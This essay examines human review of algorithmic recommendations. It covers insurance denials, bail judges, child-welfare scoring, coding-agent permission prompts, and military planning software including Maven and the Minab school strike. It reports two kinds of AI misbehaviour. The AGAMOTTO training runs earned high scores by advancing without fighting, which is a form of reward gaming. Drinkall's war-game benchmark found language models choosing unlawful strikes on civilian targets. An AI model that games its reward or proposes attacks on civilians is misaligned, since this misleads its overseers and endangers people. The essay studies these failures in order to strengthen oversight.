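Reviewers who take the time to check may put their jobs at risk. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day said that the company tracked how long its doctors took, and that in 2020 her bosses warned her to work faster or risk losing her job. She described the incentive as "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers." She had been finding mistakes in files prepared by nurses, such as the wrong name, body part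 or disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file and prevented an almost certain denial.

This is one former employee's account, and the mistakes came from people, not AI. But a doctor checking an AI's work would face the same incentive if managers counted only her speed. Catching each mistake would make her look slower, and the benefit would go to a patient the managers never met.

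Another insurer, UnitedHealth, allegedly punished disagreement more directly. Its nH Predict software compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of rehabilitation they should need. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of the industry, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's prediction. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no discretion, though a target for the average would have left them more.

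Unlike a deviation cost, this kind of penalty applies even when the override is right, so it can lead staff to follow a prediction they know is wrong.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. According to the complaint, patients won about 90% of their appeals, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower than 90%. With so few appeals, staff who approve a wrong denial would almost never hear about it.

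### Whether overrides improve decisions

More time and smaller penalties would probably lead to more overrides, but not necessarily to better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges received risk scores from one to six and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode about 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

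Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to separate the judges' estimates of risk from their thresholds. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them commit a crime or miss court. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of those would have done so, the judge's overrides led to two extra cases of misconduct. A judge who is more cautious than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order would do as well as the algorithm on this test.

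The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so the researchers could compare strict and lenient judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

In one study, judges' overrides of an algorithm increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. When overriding it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice.

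The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which are weak predictors of risk, and were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant's arrest for a violent crime, with no detectable change in misconduct.

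A court that limited the number of overrides would therefore restrain its best judges along with the others. It would do better to measure whether each judge's overrides help, though this takes many cases. Training might also help if judges can learn which information to ignore, but the study didn't test training.

These judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. With more time to question defendants, they might have found more useful information, or just more reasons to trust their first impression. The comparison is also based only on misconduct. The law in that city tells bail judges to consider nothing else, but a sentencing judge, for example, has other aims.

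### A fault that showed staff the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also flags the highest-risk cases, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case without an investigation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied what happened when a technical fault made the tool display wrong scores.

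The fault mostly came from database searches that returned zeros instead of real information about a family. The displayed score was too low in 53% of the 10,946 cases, too high in 24% and correct in 22%, though most errors were small. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared cases with the same correct score.

Workers were more likely to investigate a case when its displayed score was too low than when the score was correct. These investigations also more often led to services for the family or reopened an old case. This suggests the workers noticed dangers that the score had missed. They investigated cases that deserved a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

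The fault wasn't random, so the cases with low displayed scores may have been more dangerous in ways that the correct score didn't capture either. This makes it hard to say how much the workers corrected the tool, but they must have used other information.

The workers could easily get that information because they had heard the phone call and could look up the family's records, which were still correct. Many had also done the job before the tool existed. New staff who had always relied on the score might be less likely to notice a fault.

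The same people can catch a broken tool and make a working one less accurate. The hotline study tested whether workers noticed errors, while the bail study compared judges with a normally working algorithm. An institution may therefore want staff to override rarely but keep the skills to notice when something has gone wrong. It may also value overrides for reasons other than accuracy. In Allegheny, workers investigated 62% of cases involving Black children and 53% of others. If the tool had decided alone, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a wider gap.

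Staff may also stop paying attention to a tool that works. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western US where, because of a technical limitation, child protection teams could see a risk score only in morning meetings. With the score, teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk reports, but this effect faded over time. Their decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. A low score may have helped teams justify closing a case, or it may simply have informed their decision.

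### Review rules and a defensive judge's threshold

Rules about approval, reasons and audits change what a decision-maker risks by agreeing or disagreeing. For example, the judge who fears hostile press coverage has a personal loss of 1 from a needless detention and 9 from a release that goes wrong, while the court wants a threshold of 20%. The table uses invented figures to show how some rules could move the judge's threshold.

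| Rule | Effect on the judge | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Losses of 1 and 9 | 10% |
| A supervisor has to approve each release | Every release costs an extra 0.5 | 5% |
| The judge has to give reasons for every decision | Every decision costs an extra 0.5 | 10% |
| A second judge has to approve each release and shares the blame | The loss from a bad release falls to 4.5 | 18% |
| Auditors look for needless detentions | The expected loss from a needless detention rises to 2.25 | 20% |
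| Superiors accept a careful procedure as a defence | The loss from a bad release falls to 4 | 20% |

Requiring approval only for releases makes the judge more cautious, because releasing someone then takes extra work. Requiring reasons for every decision doesn't change the judge's threshold, because the judge has to give them whichever option they choose. The last three rules bring the judge closer to the court's policy.

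### A second reader

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. The benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each radiologist misses 100 of 1,000 cancers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about 10. But if the second radiologist sees the first one's answers and agrees with 90% of the mistakes, both will miss 90. Two radiologists may also be more likely to make the same mistake if they both see the same wrong AI result before they start.

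Double reading also doubles the work. If the hospital hires nobody, the time each reader has per case falls from 72 seconds to 36. Sweden's MASAI trial tried to save time by having an AI system sort the mammograms by risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest, and one radiologist read each of the others. Screening with the AI found at least as many cancers as ordinary double reading and required far fewer readings. The radiologists could see the AI's risk scores, so the trial did not test whether independent reading prevents automation bias.

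The rule for settling disagreements between readers matters a lot to a defensive radiologist. If the hospital orders more tests whenever either reader is worried, neither can dismiss the other's false alarm. If a third reader settles disagreements, the group can dismiss a false alarm without one person taking all the blame. But each reader may become careless, believing that somebody else will catch the mistake.

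### More review for severe and irreversible decisions

An institution can also free time for important cases by checking minor ones less. A reviewer with six hours for 300 cases could spend 72 seconds on each, or spend 20 seconds on each of 270 minor cases and nine minutes on each of the other 30. The second approach is better as long as someone can tell in advance which cases matter. A dangerous case wrongly classed as minor would get 20 seconds of review instead of 72.

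Severity and reversibility are reasonable ways to sort cases, but institutions tend to judge both from their own point of view. A bank can unfreeze an account in a minute, but a customer who missed a rent payment because of the freeze and lost her flat can't get it back as easily. The bank should therefore consider what could happen to the customer while the account is wrongly frozen.

Allegheny's flag adds review on only one side, since workers need a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk case but not to investigate it. The fault wrongly flagged 41 cases. Workers investigated these cases more often than similar ones without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. Fogliato and colleagues see a hint of automation bias. The workers may instead have recognised that the cases were minor but decided that closing them wasn't worth an argument with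 a supervisor, which would be a defensive decision. With only 41 cases, the study can't establish either explanation, or even that the flag had an effect.

The county may still be right to have the rule, since failing to investigate when a child is in danger can be fatal. But needless investigations also harm families. If the county wants to limit both mistakes, it could also ask supervisors to review some investigations of low-risk families.

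### Reasons for agreeing and checks on agreements

Institutions often require reviewers to give a reason for overriding the AI but not for agreeing with it. This rule discourages careless overrides and creates a useful record, but it makes agreement the easier choice. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove this difference, but at 30 seconds per case, writing reasons for 300 decisions would take two and a half hours of a six-hour shift. Reviewers would probably start pasting in the same sentence or having a language model write their reasons.

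A less demanding approach is to ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, or to ask for one specific fact that the reviewer can find only by opening the file. For the bank employee, this fact might be the purpose of the suspicious payment, and being unable to name it would show that the employee had not checked.

Audits can catch mistakes that nobody complains about. If only 0.2% of patients appeal, an insurer that studies only appeals learns almost nothing about its other denials. It could have an independent doctor review a random 5% of the cases in which staff agreed with the software. For a reviewer who agrees 300 times a day, that is 15 cases a day. If 2% of the agreements are wrong, the audit will find about six mistakes in 20 working days, assuming the auditor recognises them. The auditor should decide from the file before seeing the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's answer,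 because seeing them first may lead the auditor to repeat the same mistake.

An audit can give people a personal reason to avoid mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, but the penalties may have to be harsh to have much effect. In the table, the judge's expected loss from a needless detention has to rise by 1.25. If auditors find one needless detention in 20, the penalty for each one they find would have to be 25, almost three times the loss from bad press. It would be easier to check more cases, or to protect judges when a reasonable release goes wrong. In bail courts, where nobody can prove that a particular detention was needless, an auditor could only check whether it was reasonable given what the judge knew.

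An institution can also test its reviewers by adding invented cases, with recommendations known to be wrong, to their work. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The fault in Allegheny was an accidental test of this kind, but a deliberate one would use invented families and remove the cases before anybody acted on them. Such tests measure whether reviewers would reject wrong advice, which a count of overrides can't. Reviewers might become suspicious of everything, though, if errors were much more common in the tests than in real work.

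### Answering for the procedure or for the result

Superiors can hold people responsible for the result of a decision or for how they reached it. Responsibility for results gives people a reason to use everything they know, but it also means they are punished for bad luck.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Shortly before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so public scrutiny made judges agree with the algorithm more without making them use it better.

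This is stronger evidence than the Kentucky data that personal consequences affect how judges respond to a recommendation, because judges learn nothing about a defendant from the timing of an election. But it doesn't show that judges feared overriding the algorithm in particular. They may have wanted to look tough on crime, and high-risk defendants were the obvious people to detain.

The kind of scrutiny seems to matter. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. A judge facing an election, by contrast, answers to voters, most of whom have not read the file, and can easily guess how they would react to a murder by somebody on bail.

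In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students on a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for results can therefore help, as well as accountability for procedure. But the students' task had clear right answers, and accountability for accuracy may be more harmful in jobs where only one type of mistake is visible.

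Judging people by their procedure protects a judge who releases a defendant with a 15% risk for good reasons and is unlucky, but it also protects one who fills in every box without thinking. Superiors could ask what evidence would have changed the decision, to help tell the two apart. They also need to decide what counts as a careful procedure before anything goes wrong, because no procedure will look careful enough once a defendant has killed someone.

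### Permission prompts for software agents

Software agents make the workload problem worse because a single task can involve hundreds of small actions. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users can also approve some types of action in advance, and both companies have moved towards interrupting people mainly for actions that look risky.

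A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one in 200 actions is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99.5% of actions, and a user who never reads the prompts approves 100%. To tell the two apart, a company would have to look at how users respond to the dangerous actions.

Suppose a user who sees all 200 prompts pays so little attention that they stop only 30% of the dangerous actions. The company then adds a filter that lets 180 actions through automatically and shows the user the remaining 20. With fewer prompts, the user stops 80% of the dangerous actions they see. If the filter wrongly lets through 10% of the dangerous actions, the user and the filter together stop 72%, up from 30%. But if the filter lets through two-thirds of the dangerous actions, together they stop only about 27%, and the user wouldn't know how many the filter had missed.

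The filter also changes who is responsible. Users have some control over a dangerous action that appears on the screen, even if they approve it without reading, but none over an action that the filter approves. The company that designed the filter, or the employer that chose its settings, has taken over that part of the decision. The filter is an approval tier and has the same weakness as the others, since it depends on recognising a dangerous action in advance. This is difficult because the same action, such as deleting a file, may be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another.

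### Which developers accept AI decisions by default

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work. The researchers rated 1,535 answers from 448 people by how much independence each would give the AI. In 74% of the answers, a developer would still have to approve the AI's work before it took effect, or the AI would have an even smaller role. In the other 26%, the AI could go ahead without approval, with the developer keeping a veto in 10% and the AI working almost entirely alone in 16%.

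Developers who described themselves as more tolerant of risk were more willing to let AI decide by default. The odds ratio was 1.46 for each standard deviation of risk tolerance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 2.07. For example, if one group would give up required approval in 26% of cases, a group one standard deviation more tolerant of risk would do so in about 34%. The interval is wide, and its lower end is close to 1, which would mean no relationship.

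The survey found an association, but it can't show that risk tolerance caused the preference. People who have used AI successfully may have become more relaxed about risk, or some teams may attract bold people and also do work that is easy to automate. The survey measured a general attitude, not a risk threshold. Developers gave their preferences for the next one to three years, so the results don't show how often they approve an agent's work without reading it. All the developers surveyed worked at one company that strongly encourages AI use.

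Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all (odds ratio 0.82). But accountability was not clearly related to whether they insisted on approving the work before it took effect (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.76 to 1.09). Choudhuri and colleagues recommend holding developers accountable for how they review the AI's work as well as for the finished product, but did not test this.

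Demanding work had the opposite effect to accountability. The more mental effort a task required, the more willing developers were to let AI decide by default (odds ratio 1.20). One developer wrote that there was "simply too much work to do" to keep doing it all themselves. If developers act on these preferences, a company that lets each of them choose when to review an agent's actions will get the least checking from those who are comfortable with risk or overloaded, whatever the risk to its customers.

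## AI-generated options in military planning and targeting

To explain where AI could help, Park and colleagues describe a battalion commander who is ordered to capture Hill 500 and has a staff to work out how. Two enemy companies and a platoon hold the ground in front of the hill, ridges protect them, and the easiest way in is a road called Route 1.

The staff first analyse the mission. The order from headquarters covers the situation, the task, the plan of the larger force, supplies and communications. The staff also look for tasks that the order implies but does not state, such as securing the road. They then draft several courses of action, each specifying which units go where, when and with what support. Next they play out each plan against what the enemy is most likely to do. Finally they compare the plans and recommend one, which the commander approves, changes or rejects.

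A US Army commander normally tells the staff which risks to take before they start drafting options. The commander might accept a weakly guarded flank in order to concentrate forces on a hill, but refuse to risk the only bridge behind it. These instructions express the commander's risk tolerance, though they seldom include a probability.

The Army also requires more senior officers to accept larger risks, grading the risk that remains after precautions from low to extremely high. For strikes expected to kill civilians, the level of approval has sometimes depended on a numerical threshold. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilians planners expect a strike to kill. Leaked documents and testimony suggest that in Iraq in 2003, strikes with a value of 30 needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the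 president. The reported threshold in Afghanistan in 2008 was 35.

These numbers determine who must approve a strike, but they don't set how many deaths are acceptable. Ten strikes that were each expected to kill 25 civilians would together be expected to kill 250, yet none would need approval from Washington. A planner in a hurry also has a reason to estimate 29 deaths, because that avoids waiting for approval. And the rule works only if the planner knows that civilians are there.

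### Planning software and the commander's risk limit

Park and colleagues propose AI for every step before the commander's decision. A language model would read the order, and other models would combine images, radio traffic and reports into a map of the enemy. The system would then generate plans, simulate them and recommend the best one. Corbett (2026), of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes *AGAMOTTO*, a prototype for much smaller units. It is meant to help squad and platoon leaders, who often have only a few hours to plan and no staff.

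| | Park and colleagues' design | AGAMOTTO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Orders, terrain, weather, own forces, live information about the enemy | Mission, terrain, positions of both sides; weather and unit strengths are planned |
| Output | Several plans and a recommendation | A simulation of the leader's own plan, or a new plan |
| Basis for comparing plans | Chance of success, expected damage, reliability | Points for enemies killed, soldiers lost and movement |
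| Commander's risk limit as an input | None specified | None |
| Civilians | Planners map hospitals and similar sites, but civilian harm is not a named criterion | No effect on the score |
| Testing | None | Early trials on a computer, with no users |

The order given to Park's system includes the higher commander's aims and criteria for success, so it could also include a limit on risk. But the design has no separate place for such a limit, and at one step it selects the plan with the highest chance of success. Suppose one plan has an 80% chance of success and would lose a third of the battalion, while another has a 75% chance and would lose a tenth. The system would select the first plan at that step. A later step would show the commander the plan's weaknesses, but someone would have to notice how many more soldiers would be lost for an extra five percentage points.

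A mistake early in the process would also affect every plan on the list. Park's system would use the enemy's usual tactics to guess where unseen units are, and draw them with dashed lines to show the uncertainty. If the guess is wrong, choosing a different plan may not help, because the software would have tested all of them against the same assumed enemy positions.

AGAMOTTO's risk tolerance is easier to determine because Corbett publishes the scoring. The software learns by trial and error in a simulated village, where a squad of about ten soldiers attacks another of the same size. It gains 0.45 points for each enemy killed and loses 0.50 for each of its own soldiers killed. Destroying the whole enemy squad adds another 5 points, and losing its own squad subtracts another 5. Leaving out the small points for movement, a plan that kills all ten enemies and loses nine of the squad's ten soldiers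 therefore scores 4.5 + 5 − 4.5 = 5, compared with about 0 for staying out of the fight.

The scoring is also risk-neutral. Suppose one plan is certain to destroy the enemy and lose four soldiers, which scores 7.5. Another has a 90% chance of destroying the enemy without losses and a 10% chance of losing the whole squad for nothing. Its expected score is 0.9 × 9.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.55, so the software ranks it slightly higher. That may be a reasonable choice, since it loses one soldier on average instead of four. But a leader whose superior will not accept more than a 5% chance of losing the squad cannot enter that limit in the software.

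None of the five training set-ups that Corbett tried met the standard for success. In three of them, the squad killed nobody and lost nobody, yet earned between 7.75 and 8.66 points. In the set-up where the squad did kill enemies, it earned only 2.04. Corbett thinks the software settled too early on a mediocre approach. This may have happened because each move towards the enemy earns 0.002 points. Over 5,000 steps, a squad that keeps approaching without arriving could collect up to 10 points, twice the bonus for winning.

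Corbett now hopes to start the learning from the leader's own plan. This could carry the leader's caution into the software's proposals, but the leader might also mistake a polished version of the plan for independent support. Nobody has tested this approach yet. A simpler addition would be to simulate each plan many times and discard those that lose the squad too often. The simulation would need to be realistic enough, however, and at present its soldiers can't take cover in buildings or call for artillery.

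### Planning an attack and nominating a target

A plan for Hill 500 is a proposal about what to do, but a target nomination also includes a factual claim, for example that a certain building is a barracks. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that objections to one kind of military AI often do not apply to another, and they treat software that processes intelligence separately from software that recommends targets.

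A stricter risk limit may still rule out a plan whose danger the staff have underestimated. But if they wrongly believe that a school is a barracks, they will expect few or no civilian deaths, and the strike will pass even a very strict limit.

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, can be used for both planning and targeting. It combines more than 150 sources of data. At a Palantir conference on 12 March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how the system was used in the war with Iran. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target, and generated courses of action that covered the direction of attack and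 the weapons to use.

The role of language models is less certain. Park and colleagues cite a Washington Post article of 4 March which reported that Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which helped to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. According to Futurism, sources told the New York Times that it helps to "identify points of interest". The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This figure comes from press reports, not an official account, and "suggested" could mean that Claude found new sites or that it ranked sites already on a list. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day, but these were not necessarily the ones Claude suggested.

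### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Other counts are higher. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths.

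The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war.

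The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's findings, adds that a US analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. Planners reportedly used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly painted structures and a football field, so either the reported age or the description of the planners' images may be wrong.

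The people who might have caught the mistake had little time or were no longer there. The White House wanted an overwhelming attack, which left less time for final checks on targets. Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says civilian-protection teams were cut by about 90%. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one and did not review the site. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 167 hours to review 1,000 targets.

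Most of this comes from unnamed officials who described an internal Pentagon inquiry that began in March. Officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months, but in October the Pentagon still called it ongoing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to release nothing before the US elections. UN investigators have found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although an official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

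### What AI did at Minab

The public accounts disagree about whether AI proposed the school as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said people would have selected a fixed site like the Minab base in advance. 24ur's *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian article on the Bloomberg investigation, notes that Bloomberg does not conclude that AI chose the school. It reports that Maven received the site along with many other potential targets. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school. Both could be true if people entered the site and Maven then ranked it highly, but outsiders can't tell without the Pentagon's report.

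There is more agreement that people trusted Maven too much. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software had caused the strike. If both accounts are accurate, the staff relied on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing. This is a form of automation bias in which people assume nothing is wrong because the machine gave no warning. Since the strike, Palantir has added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence and look for reasons not to attack a site.

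Knowing that a human approved the strike is not enough to establish who was responsible for it. David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that he believed a person made the final decision, and Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, insisted that humans had approved the strike. If the approver saw the site labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, with no warning attached, they could have refused but may not have known of any reason to.

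The approver might still be to blame for not checking. Just Security points out that the law of war has to deal with strikes based on inaccurate intelligence, and that navy buildings on the same block were lawful targets. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The school had its own website and was marked on Google Maps, so checking may have taken a few minutes. The people who shortened the schedule and cut the review team could have expected more mistakes like this.

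Personal incentives may have contributed too, although no evidence about them is public. A planner who held back a target would have had to explain the delay immediately to superiors who wanted speed, but might never have heard about a bad target they let through, since nobody could investigate 1,000 strikes as closely as this one.

### Language models in war games

Drinkall's October 2025 benchmark tested which targets language models choose when nobody stops them. In each game, one model played all six imaginary countries in an aerial conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each model played 30 games of 14 turns, and on each turn every country picked three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, five each on military, civilian and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

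To measure harm, Drinkall gave every civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths, based on three real attacks of the same type. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games with at least one civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per game | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
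| Dual-use strikes per game | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Every model sometimes chose to deliberately attack civilian targets, which violates the law of war. The strikes also became more harmful as the games went on, so testing a model on a single question could miss the problem. Drinkall concludes that when an army picks a model, it also picks how much legal and moral risk to accept. The evidence for a difference between models is strongest between LLaMA and Gemini. GPT-4o's number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly from either model's.

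However, the models avoided civilian targets most of the time. A game had 252 actions if all six countries used all of theirs, and random choice would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. Even LLaMA made fewer than four. Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. The study therefore can't show whether the models were more dangerous than officers would have been. All three models are also old by current standards.

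Even a low rate of unlawful proposals might be too high for a planning tool. If a model proposes one unlawful strike in 100 and a staff receives 1,000 proposals in a day, reviewers have to find ten unlawful ones. A hospital on the list would be easy to spot if it were labeled correctly. In the benchmark, the hospitals and refugee camps that models chose were identified as such, but the planners at Minab apparently believed that they were attacking a base. A model that never chose a target labeled as civilian could have made the same mistake.

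Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in the roles of opposing national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Park and colleagues take the study as a sign that such models can reason about strategy and judge the danger of escalation. A model that reasons well may still accept more or less risk than a commander wants.

There is less evidence about officers than about models. Wood and colleagues point to work by Paul Lushenko (2026) on how AI affects strategic decisions in the US military. Studies of officers' trust are useful, but an officer who is sceptical in a survey might still approve every target when 1,000 are waiting. Corbett plans to test AGAMOTTO with people but has not yet done so. The officials' remarks about Maven are therefore among the few pieces of public evidence of how staff use such a system in war, and they concern one failure that received unusual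 attention.

### The argument over human approval

The Pentagon wants AI to speed up its decisions. Its 2023 strategy called for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), and its 2026 strategy aims for an "AI-first" force. Speed can save lives, because a commander who receives a plan in minutes instead of hours may stop an attack on their own troops or have time to check whether a building is occupied.

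Better information could also protect civilians. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Such software might have noticed the new fence and sports field at Minab. People had the evidence for years and did not update the database, so removing AI from the process would not have corrected it.

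The benefit depends on how accurate the software is and what people do with the time it saves. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Maven has probably improved since then. But if a headquarters uses the time saved to strike more targets, each target may get no more attention than before.

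The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing was about whether human approval is enough. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who decides often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that AI in Ukraine has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that the military has little ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful strikes on civilians.

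The commission opened with a story from Iraq. In 2004 an Army squad leader, Nick Ellison, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story is a good example of human judgment, but Ellison relied on being close enough to see the man's face. An officer who approves a missile strike from a database entry doesn't have that kind of evidence, whether or not AI is involved.

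Feldstein also argued that commanders set the risk tolerance when they decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The software then works within their limit, so blaming it for those deaths would let them off too easily. This is right when somebody sets the limit openly, but neither of the two planning systems above prompts users for one.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Roughly, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that a person has selected. The directive does not require a person to approve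 every shot, and it does not define how much judgment is appropriate.

The directive is about weapons, so it is doubtful that it applies to software that only proposes options. It does apply to a missile launcher that points out possible targets to its operator, because the launcher is part of a weapon. AGAMOTTO fires nothing and gives its plan to a squad leader, so it appears to fall outside the directive. Maven is harder to classify, since it helps people choose both the target and the weapon but leaves the attack to other systems. Even if Maven counted as part of a weapon system, the requirement could be easy to meet on paper, because a person selects the target.

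The Minab strike shows the limits of a rule that depends on who selects the target. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates set by an officer, so a human chooses the target, and the missile at Minab seems to have gone where the officer sent it. Military Times describes the hearing's question as broader than the directive's: whether human judgment is still meaningful when AI influences targeting faster than a person can check it. Other rules, including the law of war, do apply to proposals, but they govern the commander's conduct and not the design of the planning software.

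### Records that would show a commander's judgment

An approval record with a name and a time shows that someone approved, but not whether the commander exercised judgment. To establish that, an investigator would need to know what the commander saw, what limit they had set and what would have led them to refuse. The table lists records that would help and what is publicly known about each at Minab.

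| Record | What it would help to establish | Minab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The commander's risk guidance, dated before the options appeared | Whether the commander set the limit or accepted the software's | Unpublished |
| The evidence shown to the approver, with the date of each image | Whether the approver could have known | Images reportedly seven years old; the analyst's note was in another system |
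| The AI's version, inputs and outputs, including options it removed | Whether the AI proposed, ranked or only displayed the target | Accounts conflict |
| The estimate of civilian deaths and the rank of the approver | Whether the decision went to the right level | Unpublished |
| Questions, changes and refusals, with reasons | Whether the commander ever disagreed | Unpublished |
| Checks after the strike | How often such decisions are wrong | Inquiry unpublished |

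Refusals are especially useful evidence of how well a commander reviews proposed targets. A commander who rejected 12 of the previous 400 nominations, citing old images or nearby homes, has shown some ability to notice problems. If a commander approved all 400, exercises with planted false targets, such as a school that the database labels as a base, could show whether they were careless.

Some of these records have to be made before anything goes wrong. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned at the hearing that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation, and that a small change in the input can produce a very different output. Running the software again after a strike might give a different answer from the one the commander saw. A saved copy of the screen would preserve the recommendation the commander saw, even if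 nobody could explain why the software had produced it.

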